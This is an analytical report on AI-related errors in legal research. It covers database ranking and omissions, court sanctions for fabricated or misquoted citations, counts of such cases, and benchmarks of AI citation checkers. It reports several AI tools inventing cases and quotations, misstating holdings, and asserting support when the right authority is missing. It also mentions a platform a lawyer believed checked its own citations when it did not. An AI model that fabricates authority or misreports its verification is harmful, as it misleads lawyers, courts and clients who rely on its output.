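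The Lexis survey may have a similar weakness. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions twice, once as part of a survey of all states and once for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% in the smaller searches. Seven of the eight answers on whether states exclude National Guard members from unemployment insurance changed, six of them from no to yes. The states' laws were the same both times, so many of the original noes must have reflected how thoroughly the tool had searched. A lawyer can get more accurate answers by asking about a few states at a time, but loses much of the speed that makes a fifty-state survey attractive.

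In case law, a model may cite the wrong authority when the right one is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to pick the holding a court relied on from a list that did not include it. Most generative language models picked one anyway, some in more than four out of five cases. The test also included cheaper "decision models", which assign probabilities to the choices. The most cautious of these picked a holding less than a third of the time. Combining the two kinds of model halved the best generative model's wrong citations. Models can evidently learn to recognize some missing authority, but developers have to design the tool to report it.

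### How databases choose for their users

Selective retrieval is older than generative AI. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart ran the same 50 searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. She limited each search to published decisions from one federal jurisdiction, so the six databases were searching nearly identical collections. Law students then judged whether each of the top ten results from every search, 3,000 in all, was worth a closer look.

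On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and about 7% appeared in all six. The students judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, 57% of Lexis's and 40% to 45% of the others'. They agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences in relevance between databases mean little. The lack of overlap does not depend on their judgment, since measuring it only required comparing case names.

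Small differences in how a search was run changed what a lawyer saw. In one Westlaw search, choosing a Michigan federal court before searching produced 2,920 cases, while searching first and then filtering for the same court produced four. Results also changed over time. When Mart repeated a 2013 search for "right to receive information" in 2016, only three of Lexis's original top ten cases were still in the top ten, and all seven replacements had already existed in 2013.

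Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) warns that researchers may wrongly believe one database's results are comprehensive. Mart advised running several searches in several databases because the first results, as she wrote in the ABA Journal, "will frame the rest of your research". A missing case may only have ranked eleventh, and a lawyer looking at a list could scroll down to it. Someone reading an AI answer is less likely to notice the omission because they cannot see what fell just below the cutoff. Tools that search repeatedly should miss less, but they still depend on the same kinds of ranking.

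### Questions that do not resemble the law

A search can also miss law whose wording has little in common with the question, as Ask Practical Law AI did with the plane crash. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured this with bar exam questions, which tell a short story and ask how the law applies. They paired each question with a passage that explained the answer, taken from an answer key or chosen by a law student, and placed these passages in a collection of about 857,000 passages.

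Ordinary keyword search put the right passage in its top ten results for 5% of the questions, and a standard embedding model did so for 7%. These figures rose to about 11% and 16% when GPT-3.5 first identified the legal issues and suggested rules that might apply, and its suggestions were added to the search. Rewording the question more simply did not help.

A user would miss less law than these figures suggest. Courts restate common rules many times, so a search that fails to find the chosen passage may find another that is just as good. The stories also differ from the queries lawyers type. When Stammbach and colleagues trained search models on existing legal test sets, the models got worse at answering public defenders' real questions.

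Zheng and colleagues' other test is closer to practice. It has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction and other housing law, with the statutes that legal researchers had cited for each answer. Word search found at least one of the cited statutes for 41% of the questions, but all of them for only 18%. For the embedding model, the figures were 51% and 24%. Some of the cited statutes may not matter to the question, so the 18% and 24% figures somewhat understate how well the searches worked. Even so, a tool can find one relevant statute and miss another that changes the result, such as an exception for a certain kind of tenant.

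### Well-known cases

Several parts of a legal AI tool can favor famous cases. The search may rank them higher. When Mart studied legal search tools, Ravel, Casetext and Google Scholar all used citation counts to rank cases, and Lexis gave extra weight to what it called a case's "landmarkness". Developers may also train a search model to predict which cases judges cite. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) cautions that such a model can inherit judges' preference for cases that are already well cited or come from higher courts.

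The language model may have learned more about famous cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models from 2023 on 15,000 federal decisions, without letting them search. The models were more accurate about prominent Supreme Court cases, but errors fell sharply only among the most prominent tenth. The less famous cases that Liu and colleagues found in newer models' documents were still far from obscure. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o.

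Models show a similar preference when they recommend academic papers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) examined how eight models justified their choices. When the models appealed to a paper's standing instead of its content, about two-thirds of those appeals were to citation counts or impact. These stated reasons may not be what determined the choices.

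Some preference for famous cases makes sense in law, because many come from higher courts and frequent citation is evidence that judges find a case useful. But a decision from last month has hardly any citations, even if it changed the rule. And a famous case often states a general principle, while the client's problem depends on a little-known state decision that applied the principle to similar facts or declined to apply it.

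### The duty to disclose adverse authority

In court, an omission can involve a lawyer's professional duties. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states have widely adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold from a judge any authority from the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts the client's position and that the other side has not disclosed. If the Ohio debtor's lawyer wanted to argue that the deadline was jurisdictional, he would have to tell the court about *Kontrick* if the creditor's lawyer had missed it, though he could still argue that the case did not apply.

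The rule depends on what the lawyer knows. A lawyer who had never heard of *Kontrick*, and whose AI tool left it out, would not have knowingly withheld it. He might still have breached the separate duty to do competent work, which Mart argues includes some understanding of why a search returned its results. The client is no better off either way, because the court will apply *Kontrick* if anyone finds it.

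The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for a case the tool leaves out and may well find it, especially with a different database. If both lawyers and the judge's clerk use the same product, they may all miss the same case. A compliance memo or a fifty-state survey usually has no opposing lawyer to check it.

A lawyer can reduce the risk by separately asking the tool for the strongest authority against the client. The lawyer can also look up the main case in a citator and read the later decisions that disagreed with it, which can turn up a contrary ruling whose wording is nothing like the lawyer's question.

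## Fabricated citations in court

A court can punish a false citation far more easily than an omission, because anyone can check a brief against the case it cites, and the lawyer who signed the brief can hardly deny having filed it. Since 2023, judges have punished false citations so often that their rulings form a large public record of AI errors in legal work. Judges explain in detail how the errors reached court and who was held responsible, but their rulings are much less useful for estimating how common the errors are.

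### What a signature promises

The main rule in the federal trial courts is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who files a paper, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. The signer must have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but unchecked belief is not enough. A judge may impose a penalty no larger than needed to deter similar conduct, and the lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility.

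Rule 11 punishes legal arguments that are frivolous, meaning they have no reasonable basis in existing law or in an argument for changing it. It does not punish every mistake, since lawyers often misread cases or make arguments that fail. Judge Castel reasoned in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that citing an invented opinion is automatically frivolous, because the opinion is not existing law and gives no reason to change the law.

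Courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, even where no specific rule applies. Appeals courts, which Rule 11 does not cover, combine this power with their own rules on frivolous appeals and on "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar".

Lawyers also have professional duties, and they can lose their license to practice for breaching them. The duty of competence includes keeping up with relevant technology. The duty of supervision makes lawyers answerable for work they hand to junior colleagues and staff. Under the duty of candor, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and must correct one already made. The duty of candor, like the duty to disclose adverse authority, depends on what the lawyer knows, so keeping quiet becomes much harder to defend once the other side reports that it cannot find a cited case.

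Castel saw nothing inherently improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool, just as they use databases and junior associates. But the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The judge and the other side rely on the lawyer's signature, and the judge can question the lawyer who signed, but not a piece of software. Trusting a tool is therefore no defense, although it can affect the penalty. Courts tend to be lenient about an honest first mistake if the lawyer admits it promptly.

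### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He told it to argue the point and then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up.

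Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023 after checking its style but not the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's claim over an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and not found it, but he kept this from the court.

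The lawyers admitted the truth in late May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion, according to the entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. He found bad faith because of their evasions, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up in March. Several later courts have also punished the cover-up more severely than the original error.

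Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Westlaw and Lexis both then loaded the opinion's full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image.

### Errors passed from one lawyer to another

Unlike *Mata*, which involved a small firm and a general chatbot, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) involved products made for legal research and K&L Gates, a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. A lawyer at Ellis George, a smaller firm, prepared an outline for a brief in an insurance dispute. According to the ABA Journal, he used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, and did not tell his colleagues at K&L Gates when he sent them the outline. They copied its research into the brief. The special master, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found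 that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research (Central District of California, 2025).

The special master, a retired judge named Michael Wilner, noticed two bad citations and asked about them. An associate thanked him for catching them and sent a revised brief, which still contained other errors. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain why he should not punish them. Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (2025) reports nine erroneous citations in ten pages. Wilner struck the brief, denied the plaintiffs the evidence they had asked for, and charged the firms $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 toward the other side's costs. He wrote that the false authorities had almost persuaded him. The case does not show which of the three tools made the errors.

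The leading English decision is *Ayinde*, from June 2025. A barrister representing a homeless man in a housing challenge against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, but the barrister's side dismissed the errors as minor. A judge ordered the barrister and the law center that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court then considered the matter together with a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's research and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

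The High Court ruled that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but it chose to refer her to her regulator instead. Although she denied using AI to write the document, the court said the only other explanation was that she had deliberately included fake cases. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such filings.

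### Real cases with false quotations

The problem now extends beyond invented cases to false claims about real ones. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief that cited mostly real cases but contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Hersh attributed one of the quotations to the opposing side's brief. She also wrote that the Fifth Circuit had reversed a penalty against a lawyer in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when it had upheld the penalty.

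Hersh first blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe her, and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been forthcoming.

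Hersh was fined for invented support in a brief for an appeal that her side could win without it. The appeal contested orders for her colleague to pay about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation, and the court had thrown out those orders in January.

### *United States v. Farris*

The most detailed ruling on a legal research product is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, issued on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal crimes in Kentucky, and he appealed the trial judge's decision to increase his sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practiced for 40 years without facing discipline.

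The file name of the main brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. They checked its citations and found three that were false, although every source was real.

| Source | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the sentencing rule | It states that merely being present or knowing of a crime does not make someone a participant. | The quoted sentence is not there. |
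| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The Sixth Circuit reversed a similar increase because helping without making decisions is not enough. | The quotation is not there, and the court upheld the increase. |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The Sixth Circuit removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone. | The quotation is not there. The defendant had admitted directing others, and the court ruled on a separate question of how to count. |

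The judges also searched other sources for the quoted words and found nothing similar, which made an ordinary mix-up between two citations unlikely. They ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to explain who had written the briefs, whether AI had helped and how he had checked them.

Howe answered on time and admitted the errors. A member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft that Howe then worked on for six hours. He prepared the reply brief in the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he told the court he was not familiar with it. He accepted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly verified them.

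Six hours of work on a draft is more than many lawyers in these cases seem to have done. Opening *Washington* to see who won would have taken a few minutes, but a draft that already has quotations and page numbers looks researched, so an editor may spend the time on the argument instead. Checking that each case existed would have caught none of the errors. Searching the opinions for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations, but an editor would have had to read the opinions to learn what the courts had decided.

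All three errors helped Farris's side. A tool writing for one side may be especially prone to such errors, because the law may not offer the support the lawyer wants. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his theory. LawNext reported that in another case, the Sixth Circuit quoted a bankruptcy court's view that hallucinations are more likely when few or no authorities fit the request.

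The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, because he had still given the court false quotations and misleading arguments. Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, they wrote that lawyers have to know how a tool can go wrong, even when it comes from a trusted legal technology provider. They also found that Howe had failed in his duty to supervise, because he left the AI's work to "staff" instead of overseeing it himself or giving it to another lawyer.

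The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and notified the Kentucky bar, but it did not fine him. It also removed him from the case and ordered new briefs from a new lawyer. Farris had to wait longer for a ruling on his sentence because of his lawyer's mistake.

*Farris* is better evidence about how lawyers use CoCounsel than about the product's accuracy. The opinion does not identify the feature that wrote the draft. The software may have retrieved *Washington* and misstated it, or written the passage without retrieving it. Either way, Thomson Reuters has the full text of *Washington* in Westlaw, and an automatic comparison could have flagged the quotation before Howe saw it.

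Other lawyers have also trusted an AI tool's connection, real or assumed, to a legal database. On October 2, 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* Brinsa reported in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that, in another matter, a lawyer for State Farm believed her AI platform searched Westlaw and checked its own citations. It did neither, and seven nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

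Even a warning from the court may not lead a lawyer to read the case. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling of November 2026. After learning that the quotations in his filing did not exist, a lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. He headed his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm already had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

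### Heavier penalties

Three weeks before *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit imposed much larger fines in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. The judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. LawNext reported that the court fined each of them $15,000. They also had to pay the other side's full legal fees for the appeals and twice its costs.

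Irion and Egli had refused to say how they prepared the briefs and called the court's order void. Both were already appealing earlier penalties and had been in trouble before for a lack of candor. The court never determined whether they had used AI. It ruled that lawyers should personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whether it comes from AI or any other source. A judge who follows this approach does not have to establish where a false citation came from.

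The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, on November 24, 2026. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit against the city, and the city's lawyers reported them about two weeks later. When the judge ordered her to produce the cases, she filed 1,395 pages of other case law. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing.

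Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains that the complaint covered five client matters, so the four fake citations were only part of the reason for the suspension. In one matter, the attorney had neglected a couple's dispute with a roofing company so badly that they won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

Clients can also lose their cases. A federal judge in New York ended a lawsuit because of a lawyer's false AI citations. He later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026, another judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after learning that they had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

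Most outcomes are milder than those that make the news. Of the 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated between January 13 and 26, 2026, only four record a fine or an order to pay costs. Judges more often issued a warning, and in some cases imposed no penalty.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. It covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had hallucinated. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

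The database listed 2,203 matters on October 19, 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on November 23.

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people involved had no lawyer. People without lawyers accounted for 30 of the 50 entries from January. Many cannot afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription, and they may not know that free websites carry court opinions.

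Among lawyers, the cases come mostly from small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the profession, so their 90% share does not show how much riskier their filings are.

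The court records identified the AI tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. Only two of the 50 January entries include the tool's name, which is ChatGPT in both. The products cannot be ranked by reliability from these counts, because many more people use ChatGPT than Westlaw and lawyers may be more willing to name one product than another.

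A count of caught cases depends on at least four things:

caught cases = papers prepared with AI × share with a false citation × share that somebody notices × share of those that a judge writes about

Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain a false citation, how often someone notices, or how often a judge then writes about it. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI, 2% contain a false citation, someone notices a quarter of those, and judges write about half of the ones noticed. A database of those decisions would gain 250 cases. It would still gain 250 if better models halved the error rate while new checking software doubled the share noticed, or if people prepared twice as many filings with AI and the error rate halved.

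Detection is also uneven. Invented cases are easier to expose than misdescribed real ones, so the database probably captures a larger share of them, and the true proportion of misdescribed cases could be well above 42%. Unopposed briefs get less scrutiny, and many courts outside the United States publish fewer of their decisions.

Counts for the same country can differ as well. In October 2026, a tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments from England and Wales. The two counts cover different periods and areas, and the Bureau's also includes other misuse of AI. In one case, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make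 the judge cry, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He may be right, since 2,334 is tiny beside the millions of court filings. But the number of filings with undetected errors could be much larger, and it can't be estimated from the database.

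### Whether penalties deter

Judges disagree with Charlotin about the trend. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". A month later, the Sixth Circuit justified its $15,000 fines by saying that smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", because new cases kept appearing. The new cases don't establish that, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the smaller fines.

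Charlotin's newest figures, however, show a decline. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, a drop of 19% over the period. It had only 117 from the fourth quarter by November 23, though more than five weeks of the quarter remained.

Part of this drop probably reflects the time cases take to reach the database. It held 1,455 matters on May 17. About 940 matters date from before 2026, so roughly 515 of those it held were from 2026. The latest figures imply about 690 cases from January 1 to May 17 (all 462 from the first quarter, plus about 225 of the second quarter's 435 if those were spread evenly). On this rough estimate, a quarter of the cases were still missing in May. Late additions could shrink the decline considerably, although the rapid growth of earlier years seems to have stopped.

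If the decline is real, fines may not be the reason. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have become less inclined to write about each incident.

Penalties have failed to stop some individuals. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, and one was responsible for four cases within 30 days. A judge had already found that Hersh acted recklessly in an earlier case and warned her that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. But a database of failures leaves out lawyers who began checking their citations after reading about *Mata*, so it can't be used to measure how well penalties deter lawyers overall.

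A penalty can only deter people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and State Farm's lawyer thought her platform had already checked the citations. Someone representing himself for the first time has probably never heard of Rule 11. For these people, a clear warning on the screen or on the court's filing page might prevent more false citations than another $15,000 fine, though no study seems to have compared the two.

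### New rules on verification

Some courts see no need for special rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a paper to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments pointed out that lawyers already have a duty to file accurate papers. The court dropped the proposal, and in *Fletcher* it again concluded that the existing rules were sufficient.

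Some judges have set their own rules. Magistrate Judge Arlene Lindsay in New York requires anyone who has used AI to disclose it and certify that they have checked the accuracy of what it drafted, including every citation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Other judges impose such requirements after an incident. In January 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every future filing confirming that he had personally checked its citations and quotations. In Montana, a man without a lawyer had to supply a paper copy of every authority he cited.

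Disclosure rules are becoming harder to apply now that Westlaw, Lexis and ordinary word processors have AI built in. A lawyer may not know whether a search summary counts as AI, and a judge who reads that AI "assisted" with a brief learns little about its accuracy. A rule requiring lawyers to verify every citation avoids this difficulty because it applies regardless of where the citation came from.

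Texas has chosen that approach. On June 26, 2026, its Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to changes to the state's rules for civil cases and appeals. Anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The wording would cover the false quotations in *Farris* as well as the invented cases in *Mata*. It might not cover every misdescribed case, because a careless account of a real holding may not count as "fabricated".

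Since September 2025, a statewide rule has required California courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, including how to deal with hallucinated output. The State Bar has also proposed amending lawyers' duty of candor to require them to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. Public comment closed on August 6, 2026, and the State Bar had not adopted the amendment by October.

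## Checking citations, and what happens when nobody does

Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief for the Ohio debtor and writes that under *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443 (2004), a debtor can complain about a missed deadline at any stage of the case. The link opens the Supreme Court's opinion. The name, year and page are correct, and a citator shows that no later decision has overruled the case. The brief is still wrong, because *Kontrick* held the opposite, and the debtor's lawyer will discover this only by reading the opinion.

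### The steps of a full check

A standard citation gives the case name, volume, first page, court and year, and often the exact page that supports the point. Liu and colleagues describe checking each part separately, since any part can be wrong while the others are right. The lawyer also has to check that the brief describes the case accurately.

| Question | Quickest way to answer it | What still needs reading |
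|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Open the link or look up the citation | Nothing, if the case appears |
| Do the name, court, year and page match? | Compare them with the opinion | The cited page, to see whether it covers the point |
| Is the quotation exact? | Search the opinion for the words | The surrounding paragraphs, to see whose view the words express |
| Does the holding support the claim? | None | The relevant parts of the opinion, including the result |
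| Is the case still good law? | Look it up in a citator | The later decisions that the citator lists as critical |

A working link shows that a cited case exists and helps the reader check whether it supports the claim. A failed search doesn't prove that the case was invented, because every database has gaps. Searching the opinion for a quotation will expose invented words, but it won't reveal that a real sentence describes the losing side's argument rather than the court's own view.

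A citator may show no problem with a case even though the rule it describes is no longer law, as happened with *Reynolds* and the undue-burden standard. To catch that kind of error, the lawyer has to trace the rule to the decision it came from and check that decision too.

### Time and trust

Liu and colleagues collected 323 federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, which contained an average of at least 86 case citations. The longest had more than 1,000. At five minutes each, 86 citations take about seven hours to check. At 15 minutes, which is not long for reading part of an opinion and looking up its later history, they take more than 21 hours. The benefit of an AI draft is therefore:

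net time saved = drafting time saved − (number of citations × checking time per citation)

If the draft saves ten hours, the lawyer ends up almost three hours ahead when each citation takes five minutes to check, but more than 11 hours behind when each takes 15. These times are illustrative, but they show how easily checking can use up the savings. A lawyer working without AI normally reads cases before citing them, so part of the ten hours saved is reading that the lawyer still has to do. The law students who became much more productive with AI were writing documents such as letters and non-disclosure agreements, so their results don't show whether AI saves time on a long brief.

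Liu and colleagues report that lawyers caught with false citations in New York, Kansas and New Mexico have blamed a lack of time. Another likely reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, spent six hours working on CoCounsel's draft and still missed three false descriptions of the law.

Making an answer easier to check can also make people trust it more. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in automatic summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. Measurements of trust and editing time don't show whether the experts still caught the mistakes or edited faster because they had stopped looking for them.

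Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that points out specific mismatches between a summary and the passages it cites. In their example, a summary of a witness's testimony mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, and the software warns that the cited passage supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance. They have not tested whether lawyers catch more errors with it.

### Software that checks citations

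Software could do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of the old briefs, half of which they altered to include false citations, and 300 case descriptions written by language models, most of them wrong. Together these texts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. The researchers scored an AI agent on 390 of the 1,300 texts. It could look up cases on CourtListener, search the web and read opinions, taking up to 30 steps per text.

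Running on GPT-5, the agent found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0% because it also flagged a great deal of correct text. Rearranging the F1 formula gives its precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

About 41% of the warnings were correct, which matches the precision the researchers report. They counted passages of text, such as a case number, a quotation or a description of a holding, so one citation can produce several warnings. Without access to a database, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

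About a quarter of the citations in the test are false, and most briefs contain far fewer. Precision falls when errors are rarer, because the checker has more correct citations to flag by mistake:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of citations that are false, r is recall, and f is the share of correct citations that the checker wrongly flags. If each warning concerned one citation, the test results would imply an f of about 40% for the GPT-5 agent and about 6% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8. Claude Code found a smaller share of the errors (62.8%), but its precision of 76.1% gave it the best F1 score in the study, 68.8%.

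| False citations per 100 | GPT-5 agent: warnings | Share that are right | Claude Code: warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51 | 41% | 21 | 76% |
| 5 | 42 | 10% | 9 | 34% |
| 1 | 40 | 2% | 7 | 9% |

These are rough estimates. Some false alarms in the test may have been extra warnings about citations that contained an error, and a clean brief would produce fewer of those. But even if the true values of f are half as large, most of the GPT-5 agent's warnings about an ordinary brief would be wrong.

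The middle row is close to the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed cases. For a brief like the one in that row, the GPT-5 agent would give 42 warnings, four of them correct, and miss one false citation. Claude Code would give nine warnings, three of them correct, and miss two false citations. A law clerk screening many briefs might prefer Claude Code because it wastes less time. The lawyer who signs the brief has to verify every citation anyway, so for that lawyer either agent works better as a second check than as a way to decide which cases to read.

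The agents' recall depended heavily on the type of error. Results for three of the models were:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresented content | 83% | 60% | 46% |

The non-existent citations were unusually easy to spot because the researchers used series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Chatbots often invent cases in real series, but those fakes are more like the mismatched names, all of which GPT-5 also caught. The altered quotations were harder to spot than many real misquotations because the researchers had changed only a word or two.

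The agents had difficulty with wrong page numbers partly because a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law, so the agents could not do the last step of a full check.

Checking was slow even for short excerpts. The GPT-5 agent took about 15 steps per excerpt, though half the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It often repeated a search that had already failed. Of the errors it missed, 37% were missed because it ran out of steps. At the same pace, a brief with 86 citations would need several hundred steps.

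### Judging whether an opinion supports a claim

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested the reading step separately. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether a short description of each decision was supported by the text, contradicted by it, or not found in it.

The researchers had language models generate the 3,396 descriptions from 85 decisions. Some of the contradicted descriptions reversed the outcome or confused the majority's view with a dissent. The "not found" descriptions added plausible details that the opinion doesn't mention, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or another precedent.

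Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models wrongly approved 4.3% of the contradicted descriptions and 15.4% of the "not found" ones. They were right 97% of the time when a description changed the conditions of a rule, but only 72% of the time when it added a precedent that the court had not cited. This is a serious weakness in a checker, because a research tool that lacks support for an answer may add that kind of detail.

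The models sometimes used legal information that wasn't in the opinion they were checking. One opinion upheld a conviction under New York's traffic law, giving the section number but not describing the offense. The description being checked said that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident that injured someone, and most models marked it as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error, but they agree that the description is legally accurate. A lawyer might reasonably accept it, so not every error in their count would mislead a court. The ranking of the models also needs some caution, because Gemini 3 Flash, which did best, had been used to help build the test.

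The seven models made different mistakes. Only eight descriptions fooled all of them, though 290 fooled at least three. A second model can therefore catch many of the first model's errors.

*Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models would indicate when the right authority was missing. Judges often follow a citation with a short note of what the case held. The test hid that note and offered five possible holdings, plus the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one.

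Generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions, and the probability-based decision models did so in 30% to 61%. Most of the generative models were cheap, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and ran on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

Jev, the decision model with the 30% rate, was also too cautious on some questions. It answered "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did include the right holding, while every generative model did so for less than 8%.

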